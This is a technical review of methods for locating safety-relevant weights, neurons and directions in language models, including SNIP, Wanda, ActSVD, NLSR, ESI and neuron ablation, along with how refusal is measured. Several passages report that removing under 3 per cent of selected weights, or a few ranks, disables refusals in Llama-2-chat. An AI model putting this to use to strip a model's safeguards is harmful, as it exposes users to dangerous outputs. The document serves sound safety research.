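# Methods for identifying safety-relevant components in large language models

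## The parts of a language model and how safety behaviour is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train most public models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Researchers have tried, mostly since 2024, to find which parts of a model produce these refusals. They usually run a trained model on a set of prompts, most of them harmful, score each part by how much it seems to contribute to refusing, and select the parts that score highest. The prompts are called the *identification dataset*, anything a method can select is a *component*, and the selected components form a *safety region*. Researchers disagree about what kind of component a safety region should consist of.

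### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all of this work concerns decoder-only transformers, the standard design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Such a model turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the *residual stream*. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer performs two additions:

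$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how the next token is chosen. Most of the methods rely on the fact that layers only add to the stream. This lets researchers compute what one small part added, remove that contribution, and run the model again.

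Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer contains several *attention heads* that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices, called query ($W_Q$), key ($W_K$), value ($W_V$) and output ($W_O$). At a given position, the head multiplies the residual vector by $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by $W_K$ to get keys. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, then scales and normalises the results to get a weight for each position, with the weights summing to one. The head also multiplies the same vectors by $W_V$ to get values, takes their weighted average, and multiplies that average by $W_O$ to get a vector that it adds to the residual stream. In a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, a head can carry information from the word "bomb" to the end of the prompt, where the reply begins.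 Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) looked for heads with this pattern in *From Detection to Refusal*.

The *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, works on one position at a time and cannot compare tokens. In the Llama family and many similar models it has three matrices, called gate, up and down:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{down}\,\big(\sigma(W_{gate}\,x)\odot W_{up}\,x\big)$$

The gate and up matrices each turn the residual vector into a longer list of numbers. The MLP applies a non-linear function $\sigma$ to the gate's list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry ($\odot$), and uses the down matrix to bring the result back to the size of the residual stream. Each entry of the multiplied list is called an *activation*, and it scales one fixed vector stored in the down matrix. The MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors.

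### What a method can select

The smallest component a method can select is a single weight, which is one number in a matrix. A model such as Llama-2-7B has about seven billion weights. The largest is a whole layer, including its attention heads, MLP and normalisation steps. Attention heads and neurons fall in between. Some methods also select learned features, which are not part of the original model. Researchers obtain these by training a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the residual stream as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

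"Neuron" has two meanings in this literature, and the choice of meaning affects every neuron count. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as a single value after the non-linear step of an MLP. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise studies the activations just before the down matrix. Llama-2-7B has roughly 350,000 neurons in this sense. Other authors use the word for a row or column of a weight matrix. *SafeNexus* (2026), a method for models that also handle images and audio, treats a row of the up or gate matrix as a neuron. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counts every output of every weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLP.

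Inside the MLP, the two meanings of "neuron" are nearly equivalent. With the matrices written as above, activation number $j$ depends on row $j$ of the gate matrix and row $j$ of the up matrix, and it affects the rest of the model only through column $j$ of the down matrix. Setting any one of these to zero removes the same unit's contribution, at least for the non-linear functions that Llama-type models use. But a count of rows and columns can include that unit three times, and it can also include slices of the attention matrices, which don't correspond to any MLP activation. "One per cent of neurons" may therefore refer to quite different quantities in different papers.

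A component can also be part of an update made by LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an efficient fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to a frozen matrix. A method that works on LoRA updates selects entries of A and B, so it locates safety in a change to the model, not in the base model.

### Safety as refusal

A newly pretrained model continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it on example conversations (*supervised fine-tuning*) and on human judgements of which replies are better (*preference learning*). *Safety alignment* is the part of this training meant to make the model harmless. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Zongmin Li, Jian Su and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as getting the model to produce helpful, harmless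 content and refuse harmful queries.

Most studies of safety regions measure only refusal, probably because it is convenient. A refusal is close to a yes-or-no event, public collections of harmful prompts already exist, and the outcome is usually visible at once. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared the model's scores for opening words typical of refusals ("Sorry") with its scores for words typical of compliance ("Sure"). The sign of the difference correctly predicted the model's behaviour on 94 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts in three model families. This measure needs one token instead of a full reply, so it is better suited to scoring hundreds of thousands of neurons.

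Refusal tests miss many safety problems. Misinformation and biased answers often come from innocent prompts that no model should refuse. The tests also don't detect sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects, or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model to appear only when a trigger phrase is present. A backdoored model can still refuse every ordinary harmful prompt. Models also decline many requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes requests that are too incomplete to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities.

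Refusing a harmful request requires processing its language, so the parts that score highly on harmful prompts will include some that do ordinary language processing. To identify these, researchers often run the same method on harmless prompts. The parts it selects on these prompts form the *utility region*, which many studies subtract from the safety region.

### Attack success rate, over-refusal and judges

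The standard measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. A higher ASR means a less safe model. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Many of the studies here, however, report an ASR for plain harmful requests, before and after a change to the model. Some papers instead report the share of harmful prompts that get a safe response, as Chu and colleagues do with their safety rate. Chen and colleagues use a separately trained model to give each reply a cost score, where a lower score means a safer reply.

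A model that refuses every request gets the best possible ASR, so ASR should be reported alongside the rate of *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Test sets for over-refusal favour harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. When Joad and colleagues pushed models towards refusing, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together.

When there are thousands of replies, researchers usually use software to decide whether each one counts as a refusal. In keyword matching, a script searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the prompt as answered if it finds none. Alternatively, a second language model can read and classify the reply, which takes more computation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with Meta's safety classifier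 Llama Guard 2 as the second model.

Keyword matching detects the wording of a refusal, whereas Llama Guard detects harmful content. If a change to the model makes it produce gibberish, keyword matching will count the attack as a success because no apology appears, while a harm classifier will probably label the reply safe. Liu and colleagues switched off 50 MLP neurons and tested the model on 520 harmful prompts. The format of the response changed on 80 per cent of them, but only three replies contained harmful help, all with disclaimers. The neurons governed how the model phrased its refusals and had almost no effect on whether it refused, so matching against a short list of phrases could have wrongly suggested a collapse of safety. Model judges also make errors, and they differ in what they measure. The WildGuard classifier that Joad and colleagues used labels replies as refusals or compliance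 rather than as harmful or safe, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

### Ablation, patching and the refusal direction

*Ablation* means switching a component off, usually by setting it to zero, to see what changes. If the ASR rises, the component was necessary for at least some refusals. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, and some researchers substitute the component's average value instead. Either method may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a change in behaviour can reflect general damage. Careful researchers therefore also ablate a *layer-matched random control*, which is a random selection of components with the same number in each layer. A component may also matter even if ablating it changes nothing, because some models contain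 backup heads that become active when the usual ones are disrupted. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with the value it had in a different run. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save one activation from the first run, insert it at the same place in the second, and see whether "Rome" becomes "Paris". If it does, that activation was sufficient to change the answer. The sufficient components may differ from the necessary ones. If a refusal requires both components A and B, restoring A alone does not bring the refusal back, but removing A alone stops it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the refusal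 back, but removing A alone does not stop it. The two runs can also come from different models. To study safety, Chen and colleagues copy activations from a safety-trained model into one without that training and check whether its replies become safer.

The *refusal direction* is a direction in the space of residual-stream vectors that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers, so it is not a component in the sense that a head or neuron is. Researchers estimate it by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and showed that changing the activations along it changed whether the model refused. Refusal probably involves more than one direction. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found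 typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. If they are separate, a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Researchers can still use the refusal direction to rank heads and neurons, which add vectors to the residual stream, by how far those vectors point along it.

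### Measuring the overlap of two regions

*Intersection over union* (IoU), also known as Jaccard overlap, is the usual measure of how similar the regions are when a method is run on different prompts. It is the number of components that appear in every region divided by the number that appear in at least one.

$$\mathrm{IoU}(S_1,\dots,S_n)=\frac{|S_1\cap\dots\cap S_n|}{|S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n|}$$

If two sets of 10 components share 5, they contain 15 different components in total, so their IoU is 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each set is also in the other. IoU ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

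An IoU depends on the number and size of the regions compared. Adding a region can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union, so an IoU across ten regions will tend to be lower than one across two. Two random selections of 1 per cent of a model's components would have an expected IoU of about 0.005, while two random halves would have one of about 0.33. An IoU of 0.3 is therefore far above chance for small regions but is no evidence of agreement for very large ones.

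### Why locate these parts

Researchers most often look for safety-relevant components in order to protect a model's safety behaviour during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on new data, even harmless data, can weaken a model's refusals. If a small region of the model were responsible for the refusals, developers could freeze that region and train the rest.

Knowing where the region is might also reduce the training needed for repairs. Yu and colleagues retrain only the parts that their method selects. Chu and colleagues do no training and instead scale up the output of the heads and neurons they identified. Across six models under a jailbreak attack, this raised the average safety rate from 43.2 to 69.7 per cent and lowered accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks by 1.7 per cent.

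The remaining use is auditing, which means checking a model's internals instead of relying only on its replies. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of their selected neurons to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its reply would be harmful. A system with this classifier can then decline to answer.

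## Methods that score individual weights

Testing a model with seven billion weights by switching them off one at a time is impractical, because each test would need a new run over the identification dataset. Researchers instead use methods from *pruning*, which makes a network smaller by scoring each weight's importance in one or two passes through the model and deleting the lowest-scoring weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) computed two such scores, SNIP and Wanda, on refusals and examined the highest-scoring weights. They call a single weight a "neuron", a third meaning of the word.

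Their prompts came from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful instructions. They set 100 aside for testing, gave the other 420 to Llama-2-7B-chat, and kept the refusals. This produced 7,220 prompt-refusal pairs, from which they drew 128 for each scoring run. In one version of the dataset they kept the whole reply, and in another only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". The two versions gave similar results in their main tests.

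Wei and colleagues also studied a larger unit, the attention head. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. About half of the classifiers were more than 95 per cent accurate, and the worst was 78 per cent accurate. Because almost every head carried information about harmfulness, a classifier's accuracy could not show which heads produced the refusals.

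### SNIP

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, designed their score to prune image classifiers once, before any training. They imagined a switch $c_j$ that multiplies each weight $w_j$, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The exact importance of a weight is the change in the loss (the network's error on its task) when its switch goes from 1 to 0, but measuring that takes a separate run for every weight. Lee and colleagues used the slope of the loss at $c_j = 1$ instead, which one forward and one backward pass supply for all weights at once. By the chain rule, this slope is the weight multiplied by its ordinary gradient:

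$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=1} = w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

The SNIP score is the absolute value of this product. Wei and colleagues applied it to a fully trained model and used a loss that measures how unlikely the model finds a given refusal, $L(x) = -\log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt})$. Their safety score for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix $W$ is

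$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

where the average runs over the prompt-refusal pairs. They take the absolute value for each pair before averaging. If they averaged first, a weight that made one refusal more likely and another equally less likely would score zero.

Because the score is an absolute value, a high score can belong to a weight that supports refusals or to one that works against them. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-W_{ij}\cdot\partial L/\partial W_{ij}$, which may be positive or negative. Lee and colleagues ignored the sign because they were choosing which connections to keep for later training, and a connection with a strong effect in either direction is worth keeping. That reasoning doesn't apply to finding the weights that make a finished model refuse.

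The score is also only a local estimate, since it assumes that the slope of the loss stays the same as the weight goes from its current value to zero. Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals itself, so it probably gave many of their tokens a probability close to one. The loss is nearly flat there, so its slope with respect to a weight can be tiny even when removing that weight would do real damage.

### Wanda

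Wanda, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues designed for pruning language models, needs neither a loss nor a gradient. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input number $j$ of a matrix and adds the result to output number $i$. Deleting it changes that output, at every token, by the weight times the input. Over all tokens, the size of the change is

$$I(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the norm of input $j$: the square root of the sum of its squared values over the tokens. For a single deletion this is exact. For many deletions at once it is an approximation, because the separate changes can add up or cancel. Wei and colleagues counted only the tokens of the refusal and left out those of the prompt.

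SNIP and Wanda can rank the same weights in opposite orders. Take two weights in one row of a matrix:

| | Weight | Gradient | Input norm | SNIP score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large weight | 2.0 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.02 | 6 |
| Small weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Wanda scores the large weight 60 times higher than the small one because the large weight contributes a great deal to its layer's output and the small one adds little. SNIP scores the small weight 2.5 times higher because the probability of the refusal is sensitive to it but barely depends on the large weight's contribution.

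The Wanda score reflects safety only through the text that supplies the inputs. The factor $|W_{ij}|$ does not depend on that text, so a large weight tends to score highly on both refusals and unrelated text such as recipes. This is probably one reason Wanda's selections changed less from dataset to dataset than SNIP's when Zongmin Li and colleagues compared them.

### Subtracting the utility weights

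The weights with the highest safety scores were also essential to the model in general. When Wei and colleagues removed a very small number of them, Llama-2-7B-chat stopped refusing harmful requests, but its average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score roughly 0.375, since three of those benchmarks offer two possible answers and three offer about four. The model had stopped working, so its failure to refuse is weak evidence about safety.

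To separate the two, they scored every weight a second time on a utility dataset: ordinary instructions and answers from a public collection called Alpaca-Cleaned, with safety-related pairs filtered out. Within each row of each matrix, they took the top $q$ per cent of weights by safety score and the top $p$ per cent by utility score. They then subtracted the second set from the first to get the safety region:

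$$S(p,q) = S^{s}(q) - S^{u}(p)$$

In a row of 4,096 weights, each set contains about 41 weights when $p = q = 1$. On Llama-2-7B-chat, subtracting the utility set from the safety set at this setting left 0.63 per cent of the weights, or about 26 per row. So 37 per cent of the top safety weights were also top utility weights, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. Wei and colleagues used only SNIP for the subtraction because it had done slightly better than Wanda in early trials. The choice of $p$ and $q$ changes both the size of the region and the effect of removing it.

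Because weights are ranked within rows, every row contributes the same share of its weights to the safety region. Before subtraction, the region is therefore spread evenly over the model and can't show whether one layer matters more than another. Differences appear only after subtraction, when rows whose safety and utility weights overlap less keep more of their safety weights. Wei and colleagues found less overlap in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices.

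The scores also depend on the order in which layers are pruned. Wei and colleagues pruned one transformer layer at a time, starting from the first, and recomputed each layer's outputs before moving on. The Wanda scores for later layers were therefore based on inputs from layers that had already been pruned.

"Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications" (Wei et al., 2024) selected weights that scored high for safety but not for general utility. Removing these weights, less than 3 per cent of the total, raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-chat from about zero to over 90 per cent, while average accuracy stayed above 0.5. The paper concluded that safety-critical regions are sparse, and suggested this might explain why fine-tuning damages safety so easily.

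Wei and colleagues set the 3 per cent figure as a ceiling when comparing methods, so it shows how much removal was enough and does not measure how many weights safety depends on. Describing accuracy as "above 0.5" also makes the result look better than it was. Accuracy fell to about 0.51 at the settings that removed most refusals, which is roughly a third of the way from the original score to the score expected from guessing. They counted refusals by keyword matching, which can mistake damaged text for compliance, and their test prompts came from the same collection as the dataset they used to identify the weights. All the experiments used two sizes of Llama-2-chat, and Wei and colleagues warn that models with different safety training might behave differently.

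They also ran the test in reverse by removing the weights with the lowest safety scores. Removing 10 per cent of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5, but removing low-scoring weights did much less harm and made the 7B model slightly more resistant to some jailbreaks. Removing weights with low Wanda scores made the 13B model less resistant. The scores clearly help identify which weights matter. The test is weaker evidence that these weights matter for safety in particular, since a weight with a very low Wanda score on refusals is probably unimportant for most other text as well.

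### The low-rank variant

Wei and colleagues also looked for safety-relevant directions instead of single weights. A matrix of rank $R$ is a sum of $R$ rank-one matrices, each of which adds to the layer's output along only one direction. Wei and colleagues call these matrices "ranks" and use a method called *ActSVD* to find the important ones.

It starts by running the model on refusals and storing the inputs $X_{in}$ that reach a matrix $W$. A singular value decomposition of the outputs $WX_{in}$ then lists the output directions in order of how much of the output lies along them. If the matrix $U$ has the top $r$ directions as its columns, then $UU^{\top}$ projects any output onto those directions, and

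$$\widehat{W} = UU^{\top}W$$

is the best rank-$r$ replacement for $W$: no other matrix of that rank reproduces the outputs on these refusals with a smaller squared error. The proof rests on the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, by which a truncated singular value decomposition is the closest low-rank approximation to a given matrix. Here the given matrix is $WX_{in}$, and $\widehat{W}X_{in}$ is exactly its truncated decomposition.

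Directions rarely coincide exactly, so subtracting one set from another would not work. Wei and colleagues used an orthogonal projection instead. Let $\Pi^{s}$ project onto the leading directions for refusals and $\Pi^{u}$ onto the leading directions for ordinary answers. The safety part of the matrix is

$$\Delta W = (I-\Pi^{u})\,\Pi^{s}\,W$$

Read from right to left, the expression takes the output of $W$, keeps the part along the leading safety directions, and removes from that part any component along the leading utility directions.

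Without the projection, removing only the top safety direction from each matrix cut the 7B model's accuracy to 0.38, about the level of guessing. With the projection, removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks (the "2.5 per cent" in the paper) raised the ASR on plain harmful prompts to about 0.7 and left accuracy within 0.01 of the original 0.58. This reduced general ability less than subtracting individual weights did, although safety and general ability were less cleanly separated in the 13B model.

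Like Wanda, ActSVD measures changes in a layer's immediate output and ignores whether later layers use that output to refuse. Wei and colleagues left out a gradient-based version because the mathematics was too difficult. Each direction it finds also involves the entire matrix, so ActSVD doesn't produce a list of weights that a developer could freeze during fine-tuning.

### NLSR: the largest entries of a LoRA update

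In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) look for safety-related entries in the matrices $A$ and $B$ of a LoRA update. They also call a single matrix entry a "neuron". When fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, they aim to repair it by copying the selected entries back from a safer reference model. This requires a reference in which the safety-related entries stand out, so they construct one.

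They begin with two versions of the update. One, $W_0$, comes from supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 questions with harmless answers. The other, $W_a$, starts from $W_0$ and adds preference learning on 2,000 pairs of harmful and harmless replies, which makes it safer. Yi and colleagues then treat $W_a$ as a blend of $W_0$ and an unknown, still safer update $W_e$, so that $W_a = \alpha W_e + (1-\alpha)W_0$. Solving for $W_e$ gives

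$$W_e = (1+\beta)\,W_a - \beta\,W_0, \qquad \beta = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

They extend the change from $W_0$ to $W_a$ further in the same direction. With $\beta = 0.9$, an entry that preference learning moved from 0.10 to 0.12 becomes 0.138. They chose this value because the resulting model rejected nearly all harmful instructions in their test with little effect on general ability. But the extrapolation amplifies every difference between $W_0$ and $W_a$, and preference learning may have changed the tone or length of responses as well as their safety.

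Next they reduce the rank of the extrapolated update, using the same decomposition as ActSVD on a dataset of prompts and responses built following Wei and colleagues. Their updates have rank 128, and they keep about 25 directions, a fifth of the total. Finally, they select the 20 per cent of entries with the largest absolute values in the reduced update. This ranking uses no gradients or input norms, and the method has no utility subtraction, so it can select entries that the model also needs for ordinary language.

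The 20 per cent is a share of a much smaller set of numbers than Wei and colleagues' 3 per cent. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-128 update has about one million entries and the matrix has 17 million, so 20 per cent of the update's entries is equal in number to 1.25 per cent of the matrix's. The update's entries also act differently from ordinary weights. Only the product $BA$ is added to the frozen matrix, so one entry of $A$ affects a whole column of the change and one entry of $B$ affects a whole row.

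As a check, Yi and colleagues also selected weights with SNIP and Wanda, and reported an overlap of more than 0.6 with their own selection. Each selection covered 30 per cent of the entries, so two random selections would share about 30 per cent of their members. Yi and colleagues took this agreement, which was well above chance, as support for their method. But all three scores rise with the size of the weight, so the selections would agree to some extent even if none of the scores tracked safety.

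### Expected Safety Impact

SNIP scores a weight by its effect on refusals that someone has collected in advance. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, score it by its effect on the safety of whatever the model itself writes. If $s(y)$ is a number that rates how safe a reply $y$ is, the model's *expected safety value* is the average rating of its replies to harmful prompts:

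$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{harm}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,s(y)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $x$ is a harmful prompt, and $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model's distribution over replies. One advantage of the definition is that it also makes sense for a model without safety training, which would rarely refuse.

Suppose that fine-tuning, noise or deletion changes each weight $\theta_i$ by a small amount $\Delta\theta_i$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats $S$ as a straight line near its present value, gives the resulting change in safety:

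$$\Delta S \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i$$

Each weight contributes its gradient times the distance it moves. The gradient is a property of the model, but the distance depends on what someone will do to the model later, so any score of this kind needs a guess about it. Qi and colleagues use a standard deviation, $\sigma(\theta_i)$, and call the result *Expected Safety Impact* (ESI):

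$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

#### What the scores assume about future changes

Ranking weights by the gradient alone assumes that every weight will move by the same amount. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight, which assumes that weights move in proportion to their own size. ESI assumes that a weight's likely movement is proportional to the spread of values around it. Qi and colleagues argue that this is more realistic because the typical range of values differs between layers and between types of matrix.

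Whether this criticism of SNIP applies depends on what the score is used to predict. Setting a weight to zero changes it by exactly its own size, so SNIP uses the correct distance for predicting the effect of ablation. That distance is only a guess for predicting the effect of fine-tuning, which need not move a weight of 2.0 twenty times as far as a weight of 0.1.

The standard deviation is also a guess. Qi and colleagues compute it from a single saved copy of the model, in which each weight has just one value, so they must take it over some group of weights, though they don't specify which. That measures how much the weights in the group differ from one another, not how much any of them will change in training. If the group is a whole matrix, $\sigma$ is the same for every weight in it, so within the matrix ESI ranks the weights the same way as the gradient of $S$ alone.

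Suppose the two weights from the earlier example belong to the same group, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their gradients for $S$ are still 0.01 and 0.5. Their ESI scores are 0.005 and 0.25. The small weight's score is 50 times the large one's, compared with 2.5 times under SNIP, because its small size no longer lowers it.

#### Getting a gradient through generated text

To compute ESI, Qi and colleagues need the gradient of $S$, which is harder to obtain than the gradient of an ordinary loss. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the sampled tokens unchanged and occasionally swaps one for another, so the text has no useful derivative. The rating must also be differentiable, which rules out keyword matching and human judges.

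They rate each reply with a second language model, which serves as a differentiable judge. A reply's safety score is the probability that the judge assigns to the label "safe", $s(y) = P_J(\text{safe}\mid y)$. This probability varies smoothly with the judge's input, so a backward pass can compute how each part of the input affected it. Their main judge is Llama-Guard-3-8B, a successor to the Llama Guard 2 classifier.

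For the sampled tokens, they substitute a smooth approximation called the *Gumbel-softmax relaxation*. Adding random numbers $g$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the model's logits $l$ and picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the model in the usual way. The relaxation keeps the random numbers but replaces the pick with a softmax, which turns the totals into positive shares that sum to one:

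$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{l+g}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close this comes to choosing a single token. With three tokens whose totals are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.1 gives the leading token a share of more than 0.9999. The shares still vary smoothly with the logits, so a gradient can pass through them. A low temperature brings $\tilde{y}$ closer to real text but tends to make the gradients erratic.

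The two models may also have different vocabularies, so token 500 in one may represent different text from token 500 in the other. Qi and colleagues build a matrix $M$ with a row for each of the judge's tokens and a column for each of the target model's tokens. An entry is 1 if the two tokens decode to the same text and 0 otherwise. Multiplying $\tilde{y}$ by $M$ moves each share to the matching token in the judge's vocabulary. A target token without an exact match has a column of zeros, so its share is lost. This shouldn't matter for Llama 3, which has the same vocabulary as Llama Guard 3, but it could affect models from other families.

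Putting these pieces together, for $N$ prompts and replies the estimate is

$$\nabla_\theta S \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial P_J}{\partial \tilde{y}_n}\cdot M\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde{y}_n}{\partial \theta}$$

The factors on the right-hand side, read from right to left, describe how the weights affect the relaxed text, how that text is converted into the judge's vocabulary, and how the converted text affects the judge's verdict.

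ESI therefore locates the weights that matter to safety as measured by a particular judge. Qi and colleagues repeated the procedure with another judge, GPTFuzz, and added random noise to the selected weights. In all seven models, the resulting ASRs were within three percentage points of those obtained with Llama Guard. This suggests that the method's effect does not depend much on the judge, although using different judges could lead ESI to select rather different weights and still cause similar damage. In the same kind of noise test, the weights selected by ESI raised the ASR more than those selected by SNIP or Wanda. Since a harm classifier may rate gibberish as safe, ESI should in principle be less likely than SNIP to select weights that merely keep the text fluent, but Qi and colleagues do not subtract a utility region to check.

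#### Ranking across the whole model

ESI ranks all the weights together instead of row by row, usually keeping the top 1 per cent. Storing every gradient of a 70-billion-weight model would exceed the memory of an ordinary graphics processor, so Qi and colleagues first estimate a cutoff from a random sample of about 1 per cent of the weights in each layer. They set the cutoff low enough to keep one and a half times as many weights as they need. Then they go through the model one layer at a time, keep only the weights above the cutoff, and finally sort those exactly.

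In ordinary models, Qi and colleagues found the high scores mainly in the attention value matrices of the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, the high scores were mostly in the MLPs of the late layers. These locations depend partly on $\sigma$, because a matrix with widely spread values gets higher scores than one with tightly clustered values, even when their gradients are identical.

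## Methods that find neurons by removing them or comparing their activity

SNIP, Wanda and ESI score single weights. Other methods score whole neurons, either by estimating how much the model's computation would change without a neuron or by comparing the neuron's activity between situations, such as harmful and harmless prompts. Comparing activity shows only a correlation. Switching the neurons off tests whether they are necessary for the model's safety behavior, and setting them to their values on harmful prompts tests whether they are sufficient for it.

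### Scoring a neuron by its removal

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Yiran Zhao, Wenxuan Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLP. They score neuron $N$ by how far a layer's output moves when they set the neuron's weights to zero:

$$s_N(x)=\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x)-h(x)\rVert_2$$

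Here $x$ is a harmful query, $h(x)$ is the layer's normal output, and $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is its output without the neuron. The safety region contains the neurons whose score reaches a threshold $\epsilon$ on every query in the identification dataset $X$:

$$N_{safe}=\{N : s_N(x)\ge\epsilon \ \text{ for all } x\in X\}$$

Zongmin Li and colleagues call this method SafeNeuron in their replication study.

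Unlike Wei and colleagues' scores, this one needs no example refusals. The "every query" rule also excludes neurons tied to one topic, such as those that matter for questions about weapons but not for questions about fraud. Each additional query can only shrink the region. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the region contained 8,912 neurons after 10 documents, 3,594 after 100 and 2,329 after 200, but still had 2,314 after 800. Yiran Zhao and colleagues settled on 200 documents, drawn from a public safety-training set that covers topics such as terrorism and self-harm.

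The basic method has no utility subtraction, so its rule does not exclude neurons that matter for all text, harmful or not. Yiran Zhao and colleagues ran the same method on Wikipedia articles and found that the resulting "foundation neurons" overlapped with the safety neurons. They attributed the limited success of one of their training methods to a shortage of safety neurons that were not also foundation neurons.

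#### The parallel shortcut

Removing hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would be very slow. In the MLP there is an exact shortcut, because the output is a sum of one scaled vector per activation. If $a_k$ is activation number $k$ and $d_k$ is the matching column of the down matrix, removing the neuron takes away exactly $a_k d_k$. For a single token, the score is therefore

$$s_k=|a_k|\cdot\lVert d_k\rVert_2$$

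A neuron with activation 3 and a vector of length 0.5 has a score of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. One ordinary pass through the model gives every activation, so all the scores can be calculated together. Row $k$ of the up matrix and column $k$ of the down matrix count as two neurons with the same score.

The MLP score of neuron $k$ equals the square root of the sum of the squared Wanda scores of the weights in column $k$ of the down matrix, provided both methods use the same text. Like Wanda, it measures the size of a neuron's contribution but not whether that contribution favours refusal.

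The same shortcut works for the value matrix, but query and key neurons affect the output through the softmax that produces the attention weights. Before the softmax, each query-key dot product is a sum of one term per dimension. Removing dimension $k$ deletes one term. Yiran Zhao and colleagues subtract each term separately, recompute the attention weights, and use the change in these weights as a substitute for the change in the layer's output:

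$$s_k\approx\left\lVert \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}-\Delta_k}{\sqrt d}\right)-\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\right\rVert_2$$

$Q$ and $K$ contain the queries and keys of all tokens, $\Delta_k$ contains the deleted terms, and $\sqrt d$ is the usual scaling factor.

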